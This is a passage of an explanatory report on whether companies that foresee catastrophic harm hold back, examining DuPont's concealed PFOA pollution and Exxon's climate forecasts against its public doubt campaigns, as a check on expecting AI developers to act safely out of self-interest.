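# Do Firms That Foresee Catastrophic Harm From Their Products Restrain Themselves?

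## Why might a firm be expected to hold back, and what would count as restraint?

Some companies have learned before the public did that something they made or released was injuring their customers or people who had never dealt with them, such as a factory's neighbours. Economists and lawyers disagree about how far self-interest will lead a company in that position to hold back. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because some people expect frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to avoid civilization-scale harm out of self-interest. Evidence from older industries can help check that expectation, because lawsuits have exposed internal papers that show what company staff knew at the time.

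### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Pollution is the usual example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund primer, explains that a polluter weighs its own costs and profits but leaves out the medical bills and spoiled homes of the people nearby. The private cost of production is then lower than the cost to society.

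Suppose a factory earns 10, its waste causes 30 in harm to the neighbours, and a filter costing 5 would prevent all the harm.

| | Factory | Neighbours | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| Filter | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Closure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter is the best option for everyone combined, and even closing is better than continuing without one. An owner who considers only the first column will continue without the filter.

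Economists have two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. A tax of 30 would leave the unfiltered factory with a loss of 20, so its owner would buy the filter. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes strike a bargain instead. If the neighbours paid the factory 8 to install the filter, the factory would end up with 13 and the neighbours would lose 8 rather than 30. According to Helbling, such a bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and equally informed parties. The neighbours cannot bargain over a chemical if they don't know it is in their water.

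An externality is catastrophic when it is so large, widespread or irreversible that no firm could pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses a lower threshold, defining a catastrophe as a rare and sudden accident that does more than $100 million of damage, such as a reactor meltdown or a major oil spill. But a big company can pay $100 million, and some grave harms build up over decades, so ability to pay is the more useful test.

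Liability deters a firm less once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. If the factory's owners could pay at most 12 of the 30, no court could make them pay the rest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that future generations can't penalise a company for what it does today. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which rivals race to build artificial general intelligence. A penalty due only after an existential disaster would not deter them, because nobody would be alive to pay it.

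### Why recklessness might not pay

A firm might be expected to hold back out of self-interest alone, because many people can penalize it for recklessness. Customers can go elsewhere, victims can sue, regulators can impose new rules, and employees can protest or leave. Owners also want the business to survive, and a large enough disaster would put its leaders' own lives at risk.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, set out the economic part of this case. Buyers who can tell how safe a product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. A dangerous release also damages the maker's reputation and invites litigation and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has reason to spend on safety. They add that companies consist of people who care what their products do, so treating a firm as a pure profit-seeker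 is a worst case. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market first, yet they do not all skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and the market, which already make those companies bear much of the cost of failure. The example is good evidence for the effect of outside pressure, but weaker evidence of what drug companies would do without it.

According to the explainer *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that competition and liability can limit the harm AI systems do, just as they limit the harm companies do. In the explainer's example, a household robot stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The owner sues and buys another brand next time, and over the years manufacturers learn to build safer robots. The explainer notes that this assumes the AI systems leave the legal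 order intact.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, sort the outside pressures into three deterrents. Litigation makes a company compensate the people it has injured, so it bears the cost of their losses. Regulation sets limits in advance, such as bans on a substance or caps on emissions, and punishes breaches. Reputation is a deterrent because a company and its managers lose future business once customers, employees and investors learn what they did.

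Deterrence is the effect that these expected penalties have on a decision to do harm. Shapira and Zingales write the decision of a company that cares only about shareholder value as a comparison. The company carries on if

B > π(L + R)

where B is the gain from carrying on, π the chance of detection, L the legal bill and R the lost business. For the factory, B is the 5 it saves by doing without the filter. With L at 30 and R at zero, the owner buys the filter only if the chance of detection looks higher than 5/30, or about 17 percent. That figure is the break-even probability. If exposure would also drive away custom worth 20, a 10 percent chance is enough. If the factory can pay no more than 12 in total, the chance has to exceed 42 percent. What enters the sum is the owner's guess about π, which may be far from the truth.

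Each deterrent has well-known weaknesses, but people trust them in combination because the weaknesses differ. Victims can still sue an industry that has captured its regulator, and bad press comes quickly even when a lawsuit drags on. If each deterrent failed half the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in eight. Shapira and Zingales link this confidence to a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, in which 47 percent disagreed that profit maximization creates significant negative externalities and 30 percent agreed. We cannot tell from these percentages why the economists answered as they did, so they are weak support for the deterrents in particular. It is also doubtful that the failures are independent, because victims, regulators and customers all need to know what a company is doing, and a company that keeps its findings secret weakens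 every deterrent at once.

Who suffers the harm also matters. The robot's victim had bought the robot. Trout, surveying the economics of accidents, finds that market forces provide much of the incentive for safety when a product injures its buyers, and that liability has to provide more of it when an accident injures third parties. Research that Shapira and Zingales cite found that companies and their managers also lose little reputation for harming outsiders, compared with what they lose for mistreating people who have contracts with them.

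Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when it makes errors. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value of the safety it provides. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The result therefore supports expecting businesses to invest in safety when harm comes back to them as lost sales or fines, but it cannot be assumed to hold for disasters that strike outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It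 adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

### Whose self-interest?

A company can outlive everyone who works for it, but its shareholders can sell their shares at any time and its managers often stay for only a few years. The interests of the company, its shareholders and its managers are therefore not always the same.

Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invest, and many spread their money over dozens of companies. Shapira and Zingales therefore assume that shareholders care about the average result and are indifferent to risk. Such shareholders may accept a gamble that could destroy one company if it pays on average.

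Owners with all their wealth in one firm have more reason to keep it in business, but this can lead them to take either more care or less. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose their future profits as well as their present assets if the firm goes bankrupt. If accidents are the main threat to the firm, the owners take more care, possibly more than is efficient. If poor earnings are the main threat, they spend less on care to stay in business, and take even less care than one would expect from a firm that simply cannot pay its damages. A young company that is short of money and racing its rivals looks closer to the second case.

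Managers have even shorter horizons. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that rare accidents get so little attention because people hold management posts for only a few years and strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter. The managers responsible may be beyond any penalty by the time the harm comes to light. Most of the people who sat on the board of the chemical company DuPont in 1984 had died or retired before the press took a serious interest in its pollution. But an executive or engineer with a conscience may also want to spend more on safety than the shareholders would like.

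Even the narrower belief that firms will protect their own shareholders failed on a large scale in the 2008 financial crisis. That October, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told legislators "I made a mistake" in presuming it, as quoted in *Mr. Greenspan is shocked! Shocked!* (Bing, 2008). He called the belief a flaw in his model of how the world works, according to the Washington Examiner's *Greenspan denies blame for crisis, admits 'flaw'*. His admission doesn't show whether the bankers misjudged the danger or saw it and profited from ignoring it. Only evidence of what people inside a firm knew can separate those explanations.

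### What counts as restraint

Restraint means giving up profit, speed or a product to reduce harm to others before law or the market compels it. Four questions help to establish whether a company has done so:

1. What did the firm know, and when?
2. What would holding back have cost?
3. Did it act before anyone compelled it to?
4. Did the harm fall?

The first question is whether the firm foresaw the harm, meaning that internal documents show it knew serious harm was likely while it could still change course. The firm need not have been certain, since a company that waits for certainty will usually have waited too long. It matters who read a document as well as when, because a toxicologist's memo may never reach the executive who makes the decision. A company that sees serious warning signs and declines to pay for a study of them has also made a choice.

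Cost matters because a firm gives up nothing when it drops a product it was about to replace with a more profitable one. According to Askell and colleagues, an AI developer that takes care may have to pay for testing and research, may lose its lead over rivals, may have to accept worse performance (such as a speed limit on self-driving cars), or may forgo the income from a system it refuses to build. The size of the cost also affects how harshly to judge a firm that fails to act. A firm that refuses to spend 5 to prevent harm worth 30 deserves much harsher judgment than one that refuses to shut itself down.

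The third question is whether the firm acted before it was forced to, whatever its motive. If a factory owner buys the filter for fear of a lawsuit ten years away, deterrence has worked, and the purchase counts as restraint. Buying it after a court order, or after the customers have left, does not count. A law already on the books is compulsion even if its deadline is some years away, but talk of a law is not. Some cases in between will be hard to classify, such as when everyone in an industry can see a ban coming.

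One firm's restraint may not reduce the harm. If a factory closes, a competitor across the river may take over its orders and release the same waste. The first owner has then made a real sacrifice, but the neighbours are no better off. People who rely on corporate self-interest for protection need the total harm to fall.

When a firm has competitors, unilateral restraint means holding back whatever they do. Conditional restraint means offering to hold back only if rivals do too or the law makes them. Compliance means doing what a rule in force already requires. A conditional offer can be sincere. Askell and colleagues describe companies that would all prefer slower and safer development, but each takes less care because it expects to lose ground if it slows down alone. Still, a conditional offer changes nothing until the others accept it. If two factories each promise to install a filter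 as soon as the other does, and neither moves, their neighbours still suffer 60 of harm in total.

Public statements are easy to mistake for restraint. A warning shows that a company foresaw the harm, which counts against the company if it then carries on as before. A pledge concerns future conduct, and the company can often rewrite it once keeping it starts to cost money. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

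A company that supports regulation is asking someone else to compel it and its rivals. It can have good reasons to ask. Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition, and Askell and colleagues explain that a company might want such rules because safeguards may cost more than they return while nobody is liable for misuse. But the products stay on sale until a legislature acts, and the company may help draft the law. Shapira and Zingales report that DuPont and other large chemical companies lobbied hard over the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and helped shape it. The act let the regulator demand tests of chemicals already in use only if it had evidence of a substantial risk. One of those chemicals was PFOA, a toxic substance that DuPont used to make Teflon. DuPont kept emitting PFOA until 2013, although Chad Holliday, its chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received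 book on the business case for sustainable development.

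## Why did DuPont keep releasing PFOA, and how much did the long delay matter?

In 1951 DuPont began using PFOA at Washington Works, a West Virginia plant near the Ohio border, to steady the chemical reaction that produces Teflon. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. PFOA does not break down in nature, and it builds up in human blood. In 2012 an independent science panel linked the releases to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the contaminated water had one of these conditions.

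Lawsuits made thousands of DuPont's internal documents public. Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting at the company's headquarters and to work out whether continuing to release PFOA made financial sense at the time.

### What DuPont knew by May 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 the company's doctor noted high liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later an internal laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then DuPont knew that the body could not easily get rid of it. In the notes for a staff talk, *C-8 Communication Meeting* (1980), a speaker told workers that PFOA, which DuPont called C-8, had caused no health effects but that continued exposure was not tolerable.

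In March 1981 the supplier, 3M, reported that rats exposed to PFOA had given birth to young with defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA area and monitored seven who were pregnant. Two of their babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont had suggested in its monitoring guidelines that a rate of one in five would be alarming.

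The company then quietly had employees collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. On 21 May 1984, the day before the meeting, it learned that PFOA was in the water systems of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio.

According to Shapira and Zingales, the executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to cut the emissions, or keep using it without the equipment. DuPont chose the third option and more than doubled production. The environmental campaign group EWG (2003) put the plant's releases at 37,000 pounds in 1984 and 86,806 pounds in 1999.

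However, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), the memo that a DuPont employee wrote the day after the meeting, recorded a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard "at low level chronic exposure". The attached charts described the chemical as moderately toxic, but not as a cause of cancer, mutations or birth defects. The executives had some grounds for this view. In February 1982, McKusick (1982) told colleagues in *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)* that 3M had described two further studies, one in rats and one in rabbits, that found no birth defects. DuPont then withdrew its restrictions on female workers, according to the timeline in *C-8 Environmental Status* (Raines, 1983).

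Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, which sat in separate parts of the company. They concede that the papers contain no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The papers do show that DuPont repeatedly chose to carry on under uncertainty and not to pay for the research that would have reduced it. The 1984 charts gave an exposure limit for workplace air but none for the public. Three years later, in *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (C-8)*, Smith (1987) was still asking for an acceptable level in community drinking water. DuPont learned in 1988 that PFOA caused cancer in animals but kept using it. The company therefore foresaw a serious risk in 1984, though probably not the particular illnesses that followed.

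The memo doesn't record a final decision either. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to demand that emissions end, and the product group to answer that the business could not afford it. He predicted that DuPont would eliminate all its emissions by a method "yet to be developed" that would not penalize the business. The company's later actions show that it took the third option.

### What the pollution cost, and what preventing it would have cost

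The cheapest way to destroy the PFOA in the plant's exhaust was to burn it. According to Schmid's charts, the equipment would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about 15 cents per pound of product.

To compare a yearly bill with a single payment, Shapira and Zingales convert everything to present value, which is what a future sum is worth today. A sum F due in t years, at an interest rate r, has a present value of

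F ÷ (1 + r)^t

They base r on the 9.8 percent that short-term US government debt paid in 1984. Because running costs rise with prices, they subtract expected inflation of 4.2 percent, which leaves 5.6 percent. At that rate, paying $1 million a year forever has a present value of $1 million ÷ 0.056, or almost $18 million. Adding the $1 million for construction brings the cost of abatement to about $18.8 million.

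To estimate the harm, they count only the 70,000 people in the six closest water districts and only the six conditions that the science panel identified. They estimate the extra cases in each year from 1984 to 2013, such as 21 of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease, then add up the medical bills and the value of the lives lost, at $3.6 million each in 1984 money. They leave out environmental damage, illness after 2013 and the suffering of people who survived. The total is $369 million, which they call ultraconservative. It may not be low in every respect, because they appear to double the kidney-cancer risk of all 70,000 people, although some lived much farther from the plant than others. Even a tenth of that total, however, would exceed the cost of abatement.

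The profits from PFOA were worth about $1.1 billion. The comparison of options below is in millions of 1984 dollars and assumes that the equipment prevented all the harm.

| | DuPont | Neighbours | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue with abatement | 1,081 | 0 | 1,081 |
| Continue without abatement | 1,100 | −369 | 731 |

DuPont could have kept making Teflon and protected its neighbours' health by spending less than 2 percent of the profits.

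### Where the 19 percent comes from

In the comparison B > π(L + R), B is now the $18.8 million that DuPont saved by not abating its PFOA releases. π is still the chance of detection, L the legal bill and R the lost business.

Nobody knows what value of L the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales assume that the managers foresaw the actual penalties perfectly, and discount those penalties at 9.8 percent.

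| Year | Penalty | Years after 1984 | Divide by | Worth in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.2 million state fine | 13 | 3.4 | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | $107 million to residents, about $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring, $16.5 million to the federal regulator | 21 | 7.1 | $66 million |
| 2017 | $670 million to people who had fallen ill | 33 | 21.9 | $31 million |
| Total | $1,144 million | | | $97 million |

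They round the total to $100 million and set R at zero. Abatement then pays for itself only if π, the probability of being caught, is greater than $18.8 million ÷ $100 million, or about 19 percent. A manager who thought the probability was lower than that would save the shareholders money by polluting.

By the same reasoning, these penalties could never have deterred the company from using PFOA. The profits at stake were eleven times the penalties, so stopping would have cost shareholders more than paying them, even if the company had been certain to be caught.

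Delay accounts for most of the result. If the same $1,144 million had been due in 1984, the break-even would have been under 2 percent. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if the penalties had come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million, which gives a break-even of 7.4 percent. Because of the delay, DuPont paid, in 1984 money, only about a quarter of the lowest estimate of the harm, even though it was caught.

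### How firm is the figure?

Interest rates were unusually high in 1984 and fell over the following decades, so a lower discount rate is a reasonable test. At 5 percent, the 2005 penalties are worth $170 million and the 2017 settlement $134 million, for a total of about $304 million. The break-even then falls to 18.8 ÷ 304, or about 6 percent.

But a lower discount rate also raises the present value of abatement's running costs. At 5 percent, after subtracting expected inflation, 29 years of abatement costs about $27 million, and the break-even is nearer 9 percent. A higher rate could also be justified, because a long-term rate suits a bill that arrives decades later, and ten-year government debt yielded 13.5 percent on the day of the meeting. The last column below shows the cost of 29 years of abatement at each rate.

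| Discount rate | Penalties in 1984 money | Break-even with abatement at $18.8 million | Break-even with abatement recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $304 million | 6% | 9% |
| 9.8% | $97 million | 19% | 16% |
| 13.5% | $43 million | 43% | 25% |

The penalties have also grown since 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that came out of it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay about $1.2 billion to U.S. public water systems. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year over 39 years, which means dividing by 38.3, this adds only $31 million in 1984 money. The break-even drops to between 14 and 15 percent.

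Several states and the federal government have settled too:

- Ohio agreed in 2023 to accept $110 million, 80 percent of it for discharges from Washington Works, according to Delaware Business Now's *Ohio 'forever chemicals' settlement triggers an additional $25 million for Delaware* (2023).
- New Jersey's settlement of 2025, which a court approved in August 2026, is worth $875 million. The companies will pay it over 25 years, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so its present value is only about $500 million, according to Claims Journal's *Chemours, Dupont, Corteva Settle New Jersey PFAS Claims for $875M* (2025).
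- In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced a settlement under which Chemours will pay a penalty and cut its pollution, at a combined cost of more than $450 million.
- North Carolina settled in September 2026 for $455 million, or $590 million with an additional $135 million that the state's attorney general counts, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemours to Pay $455 Million for Fayetteville Works Contamination*.

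Much of this money concerns other plants and related chemicals. But even if we attribute all of it and the 2023 settlement to the 1984 decision, the total rises only to about $163 million and the break-even falls to about 12 percent, because the penalties came some forty years later.

DuPont's own papers indicate that abatement would have saved less than $100 million. Schmid wrote that only the liability "from this point on" mattered, because DuPont was already liable for 32 years of operation. Abatement could not have removed the later penalties due to those years. The equipment would also have treated only the exhaust from one group of dryers. About as much PFOA went into the river as into the air, and DuPont planned to reduce the river discharges with a substitute chemical. If burning the exhaust had avoided half the penalties, the break-even would have been about 38 percent.

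But Raines had estimated in 1983 that a gas furnace would cost $1.2 million to build and only $0.3 million a year to run. The present value of those costs is about $6.6 million, which would lower the break-even to 7 percent. A positive R would also lower the break-even. If managers had expected public exposure to cost DuPont another $100 million of business in 1984 dollars, the original break-even of 19 percent would have halved.

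So the 19 percent figure is rough, but in all of these versions, abatement would have been better for shareholders if the managers had thought exposure was as likely as not.

### How likely did exposure look?

Shapira and Zingales argue that a manager in 1984 would have put the chance below 19 percent. Companies at the time reported few of the dangers they found. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a partial amnesty in 1991, it received 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

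They also point to four pieces of luck that helped the plaintiffs:

1. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer named Robert Bilott. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files.
2. DuPont's lawyers had written candid personal emails on company servers without realizing that a court could obtain them.
3. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
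4. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a study of the residents, and paid them $400 each to take part. This produced the evidence behind the $670 million settlement.

If each event had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

This multiplication probably understates the risk. It covers only one way DuPont could have been exposed, and almost any chain of events looks unlikely when its steps are listed afterwards. A regulator, a whistleblower or another laboratory might have exposed the company instead. If there were four independent routes to exposure, each with about a 6 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 23 percent, above the break-even. Some of the four events in the calculation also affected the size of the penalties more than the chance of detection. The historical record of poor reporting is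 better evidence than this calculation that the risk looked small in 1984.

The company could also lower π itself. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study PFOA further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 staff numbered the copies of a memo on the chemical's effects and then collected them for shredding. An in-house lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. Heavier penalties alone might have encouraged more secrecy by making it more valuable.

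### Why lawsuits, regulators and bad press came too late

The neighbours could not sue over PFOA because they had never heard of it. The Tennants, a farming family, noticed a problem only because their cattle drank from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Bilott, found a passing mention of PFOA in the company's files, and learned what it was because 3M had announced that it would stop making the chemical. Shapira and Zingales suggest that if DuPont had lined the landfill, the public might still not know about PFOA.

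DuPont paid the largest sum about sixteen years after its conduct was exposed. It had asked the court to wait for an internal investigation, filed numerous motions and appeals, and sought gag orders. Its leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes. Courts can discourage delay by adding interest to damages, but the state law governing the trials made such interest almost impossible to obtain.

Regulators depended on the companies for information. The EPA needed evidence of risk before it could demand tests of PFOA, and DuPont was one of the few organizations that had it. The company reported the chemical under several names, which made the findings harder to connect. After the Tennants complained, a team that DuPont and the regulator had jointly appointed raised the acceptable level in water from 1 part per billion to 150. The West Virginia official who signed the first agreement with DuPont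 later joined the consulting firm the company hired to carry it out.

In 2005 the EPA penalized DuPont $16.5 million for failing to disclose information. That was worth about $2.3 million in 1984 money, an eighth of the cost of abatement. Enforcement at the plant, Washington Works, is still slow. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered Chemours, which now runs it, to stop discharging unlawful amounts of pollutants into the Ohio River. According to Fortune (2026), Chemours had violated its permit for more than five years, and a conservation group had asked for the order.

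Reputation restrains a firm only if someone discovers the harm, the news spreads, and enough customers believe it and buy elsewhere. DuPont was the largest employer around Parkersburg, the nearest town, and a major advertiser in the local press. Local journalists avoided the story, and people walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. National newspapers took an interest in 2003, after the lawsuits produced documents they could safely quote.

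By then DuPont had a reputation for environmental leadership, which it had partly earned. Edgar Woolard, who was a director in 1984, called for "corporate environmentalism" when he became chief executive in 1989. Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, finds that the company became much more sustainable after that, though its record remained poor in some areas. Shapira and Zingales think such a reputation reduces the damage from later scandals, because people treat bad news about a respected company as a one-off mistake. DuPont also moved its PFOA business into Chemours in 2015 and has referred reporters' questions to Chemours since.

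### The managers of 1984

A manager's own reputation matters only while he is looking for work, although the company's reputation can outlast him. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had sent or received the internal papers and found no sign that the press had blamed the business executives for PFOA. Only Bruce Karrh, the chief medical officer whose memos had prompted the meeting, appeared several times.

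They then traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. When serious coverage began in 2003, 19 had died or retired from professional life. The other ten were still active to some degree, but no article connected them with the scandal. Edward Jefferson, the chief executive in 1984, stepped down two years after the meeting and 19 years before the first large penalties. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont when the story broke, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell.

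The way DuPont paid its directors and executives gave them another reason to put current profits first. In 1984 most directors belonged to an incentive plan tied to the company's earnings, and executives together held about 1.5 million share options. Cutting PFOA releases would have reduced earnings immediately, while nearly all the penalties fell on later managers and shareholders.

DuPont's managers may have been short-sighted and acted against their shareholders' interests, but polluting may also have been good for shareholders. The break-even calculation assumes patient shareholders who care about every future dollar, and it still favours polluting if detection looks unlikely enough. Either explanation would be sufficient, and we can't tell from the papers which mattered more. Paying managers according to long-term results might help if short horizons were the cause, but not if polluting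 was good for shareholders.

### How much can one case show?

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, being rich, protective of its reputation and known for long-term thinking. The case is therefore good evidence that a strong reputation and ample money do not guarantee restraint. We cannot learn from one case how often such companies behave this way, and Shapira and Zingales make no claim about that. Other researchers have since tested some of their ideas on larger samples and found support for the idea that the local press matters, for example in a study of corporate misconduct after local newspapers close.

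The largest gap concerns π, since no document shows what chance of detection the managers had in mind, or that anyone did this calculation. The size of the penalty they expected is also unclear. Shapira and Zingales rely on insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but date this view to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. Schmid's memo is firmer evidence that the executives were considering liability in 1984, since he wrote that liability and the corporate image would decide the matter, though he did not put a number on either.

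His memo also suggests a simpler explanation, that the product group had reason to resist paying for abatement even if the company would have been better off paying. He wrote that the options would threaten the long-term viability of the Teflon powder business, but that the costs were small from a broader corporate viewpoint. The group would have had to pay for abatement out of its own earnings, while DuPont as a whole would bear the cost of a future lawsuit.

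## What did the oil companies foresee about the climate, and what did they do?

Unlike DuPont with PFOA, the oil companies had no secret knowledge of the danger. By the 1970s, university and government scientists were publishing papers on how carbon dioxide from burning fuel might heat the planet. The industry's internal papers are useful because they show how far company scientists trusted that forecast, which we can compare with what the same companies told the public.

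Warming is also a much larger externality than PFOA pollution, and no oil company could pay for all the harm it causes. The buyer and seller of a tank of petrol both gain, while the harm falls on people all over the world, many of them not yet born.

### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, was also aware of the risk of global warming by the 1950s at the latest, and Shell was aware in the 1980s, according to *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023). Supran and his colleagues studied Exxon because it left the largest public collection of forecasts.

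They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists for projections of future temperature that came with an assumption about carbon dioxide. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

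Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that scientists measured between the year of the document and 2019. Their first test was the rate of warming per decade. But a forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still fail this test, because people burned more or less fuel than he assumed. The second test allows for that by using radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. It converts each projection into the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

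warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing produced by a doubling of CO₂. Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from a forcing of 2.0, but the forcing reached only 1.6 and the world warmed by 0.8°C. The projection was too high because it overestimated fuel use, but the model's warming for a given forcing was correct, since both pairs of numbers give 1.85°C per doubling.

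Supran and colleagues classed a projection as accurate if the difference between it and the measurements was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some documents gave high, central and low scenarios in one graph, so they counted in two ways.

| | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate on warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 16 projections counted separately | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
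| Each of 12 graphs and tables counted once | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C, give or take 0.03. Two of those 18 are also among the 16 that Exxon's scientists reported, but leaving them out makes almost no difference.

The test for "accurate" is fairly lenient, because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily than one with none. A separate measure, the skill score, grades how closely a projection matched the warming that occurred. A perfect match scores 100 percent, and a forecast worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67 percent on the rate of warming, compared with 69 percent for the academic models. The worst, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored −22 percent. The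 best, from a 1985 study that the US Department of Energy published, scored 99 percent.

Company staff were less sure how much damage the warming would do. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes 2017, extended in 2020) classified the same 32 internal documents by the position their writers took. Of the 17 that addressed whether warming would be serious, six acknowledged that it would be and eight combined acknowledgement with doubt. In a 1983 status report, staff at Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, noted considerable uncertainty about the severity but wrote that if current estimates were correct, seas could rise by 15 to 20 feet and flood many of the world's coastal cities. Mobil had therefore foreseen a serious danger, even if nobody there could say how likely the worst outcome was.

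Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the company and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares, which is a reason to read their descriptive language with care. Their involvement matters less for their numerical counts, because other researchers can repeat the calculations from the published documents.

### From research to doubt

Exxon began with a serious research programme. Between 1979 and 1982 its scientists used a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to study how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb. The project cost more than $1 million, according to Scientific American. In a 1980 communications plan, which Supran quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Exxon's staff wrote that the research mattered because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

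The programme soon shrank. In January 1981 staff at Exxon's research arm advised against a broader plan, partly because they saw "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". In June 1982 a manager cut that year's carbon dioxide budget from $900,000 to $385,000, and the next year's to $150,000. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* compares these sums with a total research budget of more than $600 million a year and exploration and capital budgets of $11 billion. The full cut, $750,000 a year, was less than 0.01% of the exploration and capital budgets.

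The cut has a reasonable defence. Econlib's *Exxon and Climate Change* notes that federal money for the ocean work had fallen through, and that neither Exxon nor the government seemed to think more research was worth the cost. Academic scientists could also continue without Exxon, whereas hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M could study PFOA. The cut is therefore weaker evidence against Exxon than the refusal to pay for a study was against DuPont. Exxon's scientists later published three important modelling studies in the mid-1980s, then no peer-reviewed climate research from 1986 to 1990.

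In those years the company turned to public relations. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The following year oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed a lobbying group, the Global Climate Coalition, which fought binding limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002. In 1995 a team led by a Mobil scientist drafted a primer for the coalition's members, writing that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect and that the sceptics' rival theories were unconvincing. The coalition cut the passage on the sceptics from the final version.

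InsideClimate News found that Exxon lobbied against federal and international limits on emissions (Pulitzer Prizes, *InsideClimate News*). The company also spent $30.9 million through 2012 on think tanks and researchers who denied aspects of climate change, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Exxon's Snake Oil*.

For years Mobil, and then the merged ExxonMobil, bought space on the opinion page of the New York Times for advertisements written like editorials. Supran and Oreskes searched for every one that touched on the climate. They found 39 from between 1989 and 2004 in which the company took a position on whether people were warming the planet, and in 28 of these (72 percent) it expressed doubt. Of the 20 internal documents that took a position on the same question, 16 (80 percent) acknowledged that people were warming the planet. The contrast is sharper because most of the internal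 documents are older than the advertisements, and the evidence for warming had grown in the meantime.

Company scientists and company spokesmen contradicted each other on particular points as well.

| Subject | What company scientists told colleagues | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| An ice age | 1977: warming would outweigh any natural cooling | 2001: people in the 1970s were worried about cooling |
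| When human-caused warming would show | 1979–1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limited any judgment of the human role |
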